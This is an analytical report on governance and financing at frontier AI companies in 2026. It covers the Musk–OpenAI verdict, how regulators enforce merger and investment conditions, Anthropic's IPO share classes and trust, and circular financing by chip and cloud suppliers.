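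On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original structure. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break a trust, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have barred his claims (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

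Musk's suit was too late under the three-year limit if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. He said OpenAI had changed so gradually that he did not grasp the extent of the change until 2023. But OpenAI had sent him draft terms for its for-profit arm in 2018, and in 2020 he had publicly called the company "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. According to DW, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

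The verdict is bad news for anyone trying to enforce a promise that a company weakens in small steps. A plaintiff who sues after the first step has little evidence of harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue. Regular disclosure helps outsiders notice a breach, but also makes it harder for them to claim later that they could not have known about it.

Few other people could sue as Musk did. Most leading developers have investors instead of donors, and most donors could not afford such a trial. Musk could, but he also ran a competitor, and a private plaintiff with enough money and motive to sue will often have interests that differ from the public's.

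The suit did reveal information that the agreements had not. Kolter's account of the two delayed models and Taylor's description of the nonprofit's staffing both came from the trial. An OpenAI witness also testified that the cap on investors' profits was more than $250 billion, a figure the company had not published. If the cap was close to that amount, the nonprofit would have received more under the old structure than from 26% of the shares once OpenAI had paid its owners about $340 billion in total, again leaving aside the warrant. The suit also made public Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that "it was a lie" if the founders told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and changed the structure three months later.

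### Agencies with standing orders

Federal agencies are in a stronger position than California. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets a merger go ahead on conditions, it usually writes them into a consent order, a settlement with the force of an order, so a breach is punishable in itself. The FTC can ask a federal court for more than $50,000 per violation for each day a breach continues, or at least $18 million a year for one breached term. That is more than SB 53 allows for a single violation, but little for a company of OpenAI's size.

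CFIUS can fine a company up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for breaching a mitigation agreement. A fine the size of a multibillion-dollar investment could deter even a frontier developer. The agreements often also require an outside monitor or auditor, so the government does not have to rely on the company to report its own breaches.

The FTC can enforce its merger orders, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can enforce its mitigation agreements, but neither can use these powers to enforce OpenAI's agreements with the states. The FTC can issue a merger order only when a merger threatens competition, and CFIUS can require a mitigation agreement only when a foreign investment poses a risk to national security.

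### How conditions fared in other industries

The best systematic evidence comes from the FTC's study of its own merger orders. The FTC says it began the work in January 2015 to update a smaller study from 1999. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, staff examined all 89 merger orders the agency had issued for deals proposed between 2006 and 2012, and interviewed more than 200 market participants who volunteered. They studied 50 of the orders as individual cases and reviewed 24 in the pharmaceutical industry using internal and public data. For the rest, they sent questionnaires to the companies that had bought the divested businesses.

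The FTC counted a merger order as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it. The law firm Paul Weiss (2017) reports that 83% of the 50 case studies succeeded, and Crowell's *FTC Issues Report Evaluating Merger Remedies* (2017) puts the overall rate at 80%. The FTC (2017) concluded that its process was "generally effective", but Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) stressed that close to a fifth of the case-study orders had failed. Staff were grading their own agency's work, so the true success rate may be somewhat lower.

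The study cannot show whether structural conditions work better than conduct conditions, because it included too few conduct orders to compare. Economists Incorporated's *FTC Again Looks at Merger Remedies* notes that nearly all of the 89 orders required a company to sell something. The study did find that selling a complete, working business succeeded every time, while selling a selection of assets succeeded in about 70% of cases.

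That result applies to AI companies only by analogy. A competitor that buys a factory from a merging company has every reason to run it well. OpenAI instead gave the nonprofit votes, and the people who cast them have mixed interests. Still, the success of selling complete businesses suggests that whoever receives a power also needs the means to use it. A safety committee with a right of approval but no known staff looks more like a selection of assets than a complete business.

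The concert promoter Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010 on the condition, set out in a court order, that for ten years it would not punish venues for using a rival ticket seller. In December 2019, with months of the order left, the Justice Department said the company had repeatedly violated it. The two sides agreed to extend the order by five and a half years, appoint an independent monitor and set a penalty of $1 million for each further violation. In 2024 the department sued to break the company up.

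The department had a binding order and angry venues that could serve as witnesses, and it still took most of a decade to act, which is a very long time in AI. An AI company's breach may also have no such witnesses. A venue knows when it has lost concerts, but people outside OpenAI would not know if a manager had kept a test result from the safety committee.

CFIUS imposed only two penalties between 1975 and 2022, then six in the following two years. The largest was $60 million, against T-Mobile, which had made security commitments when it merged with Sprint. CFIUS found that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some of the incidents, which delayed the government's efforts to limit the harm. The fine was less than one day's revenue, but CFIUS also named T-Mobile publicly, which it had seldom done before. For AI developers, the case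 is evidence that an agency can enforce a duty to report incidents. It offers little evidence about duties to put a mission before profit, which are much harder to define and check.

The sale of a nonprofit hospital is the closest legal parallel to OpenAI's recapitalization, because an attorney general reviews it to protect charitable assets. In 2019 the for-profit chain HCA bought Mission Health, a hospital system in western North Carolina, after promising the state's attorney general, Josh Stein, that it would keep important services open for ten years. An independent monitor checked HCA's compliance. Stein sued in December 2023, arguing that HCA had broken its promises on emergency and cancer care. HCA replied that it had promised to keep services open and had said nothing about their quality.

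One dispute cannot show how often buyers break such promises, but OpenAI could use a defence like HCA's. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", so OpenAI could argue that a disputed decision did not concern either. HCA's patients could describe long waits and missing doctors to a court, but people affected by an unreleased model usually can't give similar evidence because they don't know the model exists.

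### When the officials change

The agreements that Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI will last beyond their terms as attorneys general. Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, for terms that begin in January 2027. California's memorandum binds the state and the nonprofit whoever holds office.

A new attorney general may still decide not to enforce the memorandum with OpenAI, and nobody can easily force one to. The two parties can also end it by written consent, so a sympathetic attorney general could release OpenAI from all of its commitments to California without a judge's approval or public notice. A court order would be safer in this respect, because the parties would have to persuade a judge to lift it.

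The terms in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation would survive such a release. The nonprofit would keep its votes and its power to block new voting shares, though it would no longer have to warn California before giving them up. Campaigners who worry about future officials therefore have good reason to prefer terms written into a company's own charter.

Turnover can also lead to tougher enforcement. Three successive administrations dealt with Live Nation, and each took a harder line than the one before. In North Carolina, Stein became governor in January 2025, and his successor as attorney general, Jeff Jackson, inherited the case against HCA. Officials who did not negotiate a deal have less reason to defend it and may be quicker to admit that it isn't working.

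OpenAI's overseers will also change. The memorandum named Kolter as the safety committee's chair only as of closing. His successor must sit on the nonprofit's board and not the company's, but needs no expertise in AI safety or record of independence.

### What made conditions enforceable

The most reliable conditions needed little enforcement after closing. A company that had sold a working business at closing could not quietly take it back, and managers who ignore a shareholder's right of approval risk having a court undo their decision. OpenAI's commitments on voting shares and the appointment of directors also need little outside enforcement, as long as the nonprofit wants to use its rights.

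Commitments about ongoing conduct fared better when outsiders could see whether the company was keeping them. T-Mobile and HCA both had to accept outside scrutiny as part of their deals. OpenAI's agreements provide for meetings and an annual report, in which the company largely controls what outsiders learn, but do not require an independent monitor.

Precise wording also makes a condition easier to enforce. Anyone can check whether OpenAI appointed a second nonprofit-only director by the deadline, and OpenAI did so early. But a court would have to settle what counts as a safety decision before it could decide whether the directors had considered the wrong interests.

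The enforcer needs a reason to act and a remedy that is worse for the company than complying. The Justice Department had both in 2019, when it could threaten to take Live Nation to court. It obtained the monitor and the fixed penalties only then, nine years after it had approved the merger. California and Delaware could have asked OpenAI for similar terms in October 2025, while the company still needed their approval and $20 billion of SoftBank's money depended on it.

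## What stock market listings did to control of the companies

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. It initially raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after its banks took up extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's IPO in November raised $81.3 billion, a record for initial proceeds. OpenAI filed confidentially in June but has postponed its listing until 2027.

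Elon Musk kept voting control of SpaceX when it listed, and Anthropic's founders gained a guaranteed majority of the general shareholder vote in their listing, which they had never had before. This suggests that people who supply money don't necessarily gain control in return, since sales of this size ought to show that effect.

### What the gatekeepers can ask for

The SEC can require a company to explain its governance but not to improve it. Anthropic's prospectus states that buyers of its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. That disclosure met the legal requirement, and the SEC let the registration take effect on 18 November.

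The SEC can still get more than disclosure from a company if it is willing to delay the listing. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle planned to go public with a clause that would send shareholders' claims to private arbitration. SEC staff indicated that they would not speed the registration through, senators and investors complained, and Carlyle dropped the clause. In September 2025, nine months before SpaceX listed, the SEC gave up this leverage by announcing that such clauses would no longer affect its decisions on timing.

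Outsiders also see the documents late. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June (Fortune, 2026) and publicly on 26 October, so SEC staff had nearly five months to ask for changes before the public saw the filing. The public then had 23 days before the registration took effect.

Underwriters are the investment banks that buy the new shares from the company and resell them. They can decline the work or warn founders that an unusual structure will lower the share price. Their bargaining power is limited because the fees are large and other banks want them. They press hardest for an accurate prospectus because they can be liable for false statements in it.

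Stock exchanges set rules on independent directors and shareholder voting rights. The main US exchanges accept unequal voting rights that a company adopts before it lists, but they do not let a listed company take votes away from its public shareholders. Founders who want special votes therefore need to create them before trading begins. Anthropic issued its founders' special share immediately before completing its offering.

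The exchanges also relax their rules for a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. On Nasdaq, such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and board nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. Anthropic qualifies because its trust elects most of the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

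Index providers may have more influence than any fund manager, because index funds have to buy whatever the index contains. S&P Dow Jones barred new companies with several share classes from its main US indexes from 2017 to 2023. FTSE Russell requires only that public shareholders hold more than 5% of the votes. The latest rule changes have made it easier for very large companies to join. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit because investors had already seen the new rules applied to SpaceX.

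Large investors have opposed unequal votes for years, with little success. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of US listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns don't prove that founder control improves a business, since founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on it. But a fund manager who refuses on principle to buy shares with unequal votes may have trouble defending the decision to clients.

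A lower share price would also put little pressure on the founders. If investors had disliked Anthropic's structure enough to pay 5% less, the company would have received roughly $4 billion less for the approximately 956 million shares it sold at $83. The seven founders in the controlling group own about 240 million shares each, or around a tenth of the company together, so their part of the loss would have been about $400 million. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so they would personally have lost about $80 million, or $11 million each, while each founder's holding was worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Few people in that position would give up control to avoid such a loss. Investors did not ask them to, and Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had proposed.

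### SpaceX: one controlling shareholder and no day in court

SpaceX's listing combined Musk's voting control with limits on what other shareholders can do if they object. Those shareholders have to take claims to arbitration, and the company's terms also send disputes to Texas courts. Investors and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, but Musk's control and the arbitration clause both stayed in place.

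Moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 made these terms easier for SpaceX to adopt. In 2025, Delaware changed its law so that companies generally have to let stockholders sue in at least one Delaware court, while Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of shares, for anyone suing on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion of stock. Anthropic's stockholders need only $2 million of stock to sue over its public benefit duty.

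Arbitration is private, so the public doesn't see the evidence that a trial would have revealed. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed, but it exposed facts that the company had kept private. A SpaceX shareholder with a similar complaint about xAI would present the evidence to an arbitrator, and other shareholders might never see it.

The objectors had less bargaining power than Carlyle's critics had in 2012. They made much the same arguments, but the SEC was no longer willing to delay the sale, and investors were eager to buy. In terms of the bargaining inequality, SpaceX stood to lose $75 billion if its listing failed, but the objectors had little chance of making it fail.

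### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has divided money and votes among five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
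| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote decides the other three, along with most other questions put to shareholders. With 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill all three seats without anyone else's support.

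The new money bought very little influence over Anthropic. The company's offering came to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), including the extra shares its underwriters took, or between 6% and 7% of the company. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale on the same day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The private buyers were mostly suppliers, and they received Class N shares. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock but have no general vote.

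Investors lost a seat on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong three weeks before the filing, describes the board as it was until then. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors who held voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats, one of which was empty. The listing moved the investors' seat into the general vote, which the founders control.

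The Class F share gave Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in advance that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholders. New share sales cannot dilute the Class F share, so the founders will keep 50.1% of the votes however much stock the company issues to pay for computing.

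The founders hold their voting majority as a group, through a limited liability company (LLC), and more than half of them must agree on how to vote. If they can't, the group's votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour it, then 60% of the founders' votes count in favour too, and public shareholders have in effect decided the matter. The group also leaves out Ben Mann. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

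The Class F share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the LLC for 90 days. Five would have to leave, which could take decades. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, but the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor could replace only some directors each year, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

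Giving away shares will not end the founders' control any sooner, because the Class F vote does not depend on how much stock they own. Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, under two irrevocable proxy agreements filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### What the trust controls and who can override it

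The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when the final prospectus appeared. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. This gives management a chance to object before a critic joins, but not a veto.

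The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it looks. Zinner notes that one of the four has an additional approval requirement, so the trust cannot fill all four by itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can do little beyond choosing and advising directors.

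The trust's power over directors can be taken away, as its designers always intended. Morley and colleagues called it a "modest experiment" and said the supermajority needed to override the trust would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

In late 2025 Anthropic's charter let shareholders approve the change in two ways. It needed either 85% of the general vote or the support of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* includes part of this formula. Both routes required broad agreement among people with different interests, and early investors could veto the second.

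By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the formula. It still allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes. Loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

The listing documents change who can override the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Preferred investors have no role in this, because none of the five classes of stock is preferred. Public shareholders cannot override the trust alone in any general vote, because they hold at most 49.9% of the votes.

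In their Harvard paper, Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust if its trustees acted badly. The listing weakened that advantage, because investors can no longer end the trust in a general vote if the founders object, and the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to check.

### How a dispute would play out

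Suppose Anthropic's management wants to sign a contract giving one government exclusive use of a new model, and the trustees fear that this would free that government's officials from any outside check. All seven founders back the contract. Each side's directors vote together.

| Step | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees tell management to stop | Management; the trust cannot give it orders | The founders win |
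| The board votes on the contract | Seven directors | The trust wins, 4 to 3 |
| The founders try to replace the trust's directors | The trust, through Class T | The trust wins |
| The founders put a resolution supporting the contract to shareholders | Class F and Class A | The founders win, but such a resolution usually does not bind the board |
| The founders propose a charter amendment to take a seat from the trust | The board, then shareholders | The trust's directors block it |
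| The founders ask employees to help overrule the trust | Founders and employees | The founders win if enough employees agree |

The trust succeeds in the second step only if all four of its seats are full. With one empty, the board would split 3 to 3. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the listing kept that rule, a single vacancy would be enough for him to approve the contract.

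Management might also sign the contract before telling the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave decisions such as a model's release to the directors. The older charter did require the company to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Lawyers would have to decide whether selling access counts as a transfer.

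If the directors learned of the contract too late, they could dismiss Amodei by the same 4 to 3 vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the employees who revolted had no formal say and could only threaten to leave. At Anthropic, employees hold a class of stock that lets them vote on certain protections, and on Mowshowitz's reading they can help the founders set the trust aside. A staff revolt at Anthropic might therefore succeed through a vote.

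Employees could also refuse to help. A rule that makes founders win over their staff is probably a better check than investors, who may never see how the company uses its models. But employees own stock and owe their jobs to management. Holders also lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, so staff who leave in protest and join another developer no longer have a say.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

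The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the case for that view starts with Anthropic's need for money. Its contracts commit it to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. To cover those commitments, it will keep selling shares. If each sale moved votes to new owners, an investor who wanted faster releases, or a buyer close to an authoritarian government, could eventually gain influence over the company. The Class F share prevents anyone from gaining that influence through share purchases alone. The founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, which makes them less likely to abandon the mission to get richer.

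But the trust already chose most of the board before the listing, so outsiders could not have taken control of the board by winning the other seats. The founders' share also keeps investors from electing the remaining three directors and from gathering the votes to merge the company or dismantle the trust.

Anthropic could have had the same protection while giving the founders less power. It could have issued a share that let the founders vote only against proposals, so that they could block a takeover or defend the trust but not elect directors or overrule the trustees. The share they received also lets them vote in favor. The need to resist investors does not justify letting the founders help remove their own overseers.

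The pledges to charity do not settle the matter either, because a person who gives away money but keeps votes has less reason to chase profit and just as much opportunity to misuse power. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, but these shares carry no general vote. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, has both a large stake and the right to appoint the company's board, although the two boards share directors.

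Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders helped to pick the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but thinks it lacks a focus on AI safety. The trust's four members have experience in health, national security, economics and physics. They might be better placed to recognise an abuse of political power than a technical one.

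Power is still more dispersed at Anthropic than at SpaceX. Musk needs nobody's agreement, while Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves, face directors they did not elect and win over employees before they can overrule the trust. But the listing left control of Anthropic more concentrated than it was in 2025. Investors lost a seat and a veto, and seven people gained a majority that lasts until most of them leave.

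The trustees and the founders have had no publicly known dispute, so nobody can say whether the trust would use its votes. The best evidence would be a case where its directors blocked something the founders badly wanted and the founders accepted the result.

### What the filings made public

Anthropic's listing gave outsiders information but no meaningful voting power. Early in October, loops complained that the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trust were secret. By the end of the month, anyone could read the agreements governing the trust and the founders' LLC, which were among 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus. The exhibits also included an investors' rights agreement, the charity proxies and financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom.

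The SEC's routine rules are not concerned with who should control AI, but they made Anthropic disclose more than the attorneys general obtained for the public from OpenAI. Anthropic had to publish documents equivalent to the contract behind the OpenAI safety committee's approval right, which is still unpublished. Campaigners who want to know how a developer works may learn more by waiting for its prospectus than by petitioning a state official.

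Anthropic's filing also disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Mowshowitz reports that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. That process might let one developer pull far ahead of everyone else. Outsiders can now read the plan in a prospectus, and investors can sue the company over material falsehoods in it without proving intent to deceive.

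However, securities law protects people who buy shares, and the disclosures it requires reflect their interests. Rijo found that large parts of the commercial contracts were blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock Google's funding. The rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The rules also do not specifically require a company to report which employees can use its most capable unreleased models, or whether anyone checks how they use them. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound more like a normal company.

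A listed company's ongoing reports may prove more useful than its prospectus. The company must publish accounts every quarter and promptly announce charter changes and directors' departures. The trust has no such duty of its own, so if a trustee resigned over a disagreement with the founders, the public might learn the reason only if the trustee or the company volunteered it.

### OpenAI's listing is still to come

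OpenAI needs a listing more than Anthropic did. At the rate it expects to use cash in 2026, the $11 billion from its reduced funding round would last about three months. If OpenAI sold the same fraction of itself as Anthropic did, at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would raise about $80 billion, close to the $85 billion it expects to use over 2026 and 2027.

OpenAI could probably list without asking the attorneys general for anything new. Its agreement with California does not forbid selling ordinary shares to the public. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every director through its governance stock. New share sales would shrink its 26% stake and make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove a director. If the stake fell to 20%, removal would require about 83% of the shares the Foundation does not hold, down from 90%. But the other shareholders would gain little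 by removing a director, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

It would be harder for OpenAI to copy Anthropic by creating a special share that let Altman and his colleagues vote on directors. The Foundation would have to approve the share in writing, and if it materially cut the Foundation's rights, OpenAI would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. An attorney general who disliked the plan could use that time to negotiate or go to court while OpenAI's bankers waited. This would give the state a much stronger bargaining position than it has had at any time since October 2025.

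If it listed its shares, OpenAI would also have to answer some of the questions it has left open. A prospectus has to describe transactions worth more than $120,000 in which directors or senior executives have a material interest, along with the company's policy for approving them. This should cover OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and two colleagues held stakes. OpenAI would probably also have to file its agreements with the Foundation, as Anthropic did with its trust.

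A listing might give OpenAI a clearer test of which directors are independent. Nasdaq generally doesn't count a director as independent if they run a business whose recent payments to or from the company exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, whichever is greater. OpenAI could avoid Nasdaq's requirement for an independent majority by claiming controlled-company status, but its agreement with California requires such a majority anyway.

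One scholar told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify the 2025 agreement. The two states would then regain bargaining power. They could also question whether OpenAI needed the change, because Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range even though a trust elects most of its board and it told buyers in its prospectus that their votes would hardly ever count. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's valuation at that price at $1.5 trillion.

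## What chip and cloud suppliers obtain when they finance developers

Supplier financing is investment or credit from the companies that sell a developer its chips or computing. It is called a circular deal if the developer spends the money on the supplier's own products. When Anthropic listed, seven companies that make or supply chips and computing bought $26 billion of its shares in a separate private sale. None of those shares carries a general vote. Most of the buyers also sell to Anthropic, and several had already promised it money.

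Chip and cloud suppliers can withhold computing power that a developer needs every day, while an attorney general may get only one chance in a decade to bargain with it. Suppliers' demands therefore show how outsiders use bargaining power when they have plenty of it.

### How the money goes round

In a typical deal, the developer first agrees to buy computing for several years. It may have to pay even if it uses less than it expected, as *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes of Anthropic's contracts. The supplier buys shares in the developer or lends it money, often in instalments that depend on chip deliveries or the developer's sales. The developer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier records revenue.

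The supplier can also borrow against the signed contract to build more capacity. *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Oracle borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026, while its operations produced $32 billion in cash. Its customers had signed contracts for $638 billion of services it had not yet delivered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has then spent a net $4 billion for $10 billion of shares. An ordinary investor would have to spend the full $10 billion, so the chipmaker can take more risk. But if the developer would have bought the same chips with someone else's money, the chipmaker has gained no extra sales and has paid full price for its shares.

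A cloud company has further protection against loss because it can rent the hardware to someone else. One such company made this point in an internal document quoted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

A supplier's shares in a developer can be worth more than its sales to that developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026.

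### Following Broadcom's money

Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity for five years for a total of $125.2 billion, and Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of that sum, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL.

Anthropic cannot draw this loan in cash. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus that the company can only give Broadcom notes (a form of IOU) in place of the quarterly rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid in notes would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years, or about $1.9 billion at the higher rate.

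Other lenders pay for some of the chips. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that an earlier company of this kind bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion.

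The money then reaches Broadcom as sales. Luke James of Tom's Hardware cited Mizuho analysts who expected Anthropic to bring Broadcom $21 billion of AI revenue in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Broadcom forecasts about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, so Anthropic could account for more than a third of it. In November, Broadcom bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, landlord, guarantor and shareholder, and has also offered to lend to it. But the financing is less circular than critics of these deals suggest. Anthropic said it did not expect to issue any notes before its listing, and the listing raised enough cash to pay the rent for some time.

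### What the other suppliers asked of Anthropic

Anthropic's other suppliers have made similar bargains. The table combines the filing exhibits, descriptions of the final prospectus by Zinner and in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), and summaries of earlier deals in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Supplier | Money promised before the listing | Shares bought at the listing | Main terms |
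|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Up to $42bn in notes | $1bn | The notes can pay only Broadcom's rent |
| Google | Up to $30bn, of which $20bn remained | $10bn | Google can tie the money to revenue targets |
| Amazon | $5bn in April 2026, then up to $20bn | None | Anthropic spends over $100bn on Amazon's cloud in ten years; the later money depends on commercial milestones |
| Nvidia | Up to $10bn | $10bn | Announced together with Microsoft's investment and cloud contract |
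| Microsoft | Up to $5bn | $1bn | Anthropic committed $30bn to Microsoft's cloud, and now owes at least $47.2bn through June 2033 |
| AMD | Up to $5bn | $2.5bn | AMD pays as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones |

Not all the money the suppliers invested at the listing was new. Google's $10 billion investment halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could later request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards its earlier promise. The suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public, but they may resell their shares without the waiting period that usually applies to large shareholders.

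Amazon did best. It holds notes with $6.2 billion of principal that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the offer price those shares were worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the principal.

A 12% ownership cap limits how many of the notes Amazon can convert at any one time. The cap evidently counts shares differently from the usual method, because Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing. Amazon chose not to waive the cap, although it would own 23.6% without it. That choice suggests Amazon was not seeking formal control, but the extra shares would have carried no general vote either.

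### Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD at OpenAI

Like the attorneys general, Microsoft could block OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, so what each obtained can fairly be compared. The attorneys general obtained rules about who appoints directors and who can halt a release. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever comes first.

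Microsoft made concessions too. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and Fortune reports that the agreement lifted a limit on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from 2019.

The new terms between Microsoft and OpenAI also changed who could declare that AGI had arrived. Previously OpenAI alone could do so, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would declare AGI early to escape their contract. The new terms required an independent panel to verify the claim. Microsoft wanted to protect a commercial right, but the panel also took an important judgement away from the company with the most to gain from it.

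Less depended on the panel after April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. The new terms made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, and fixed OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

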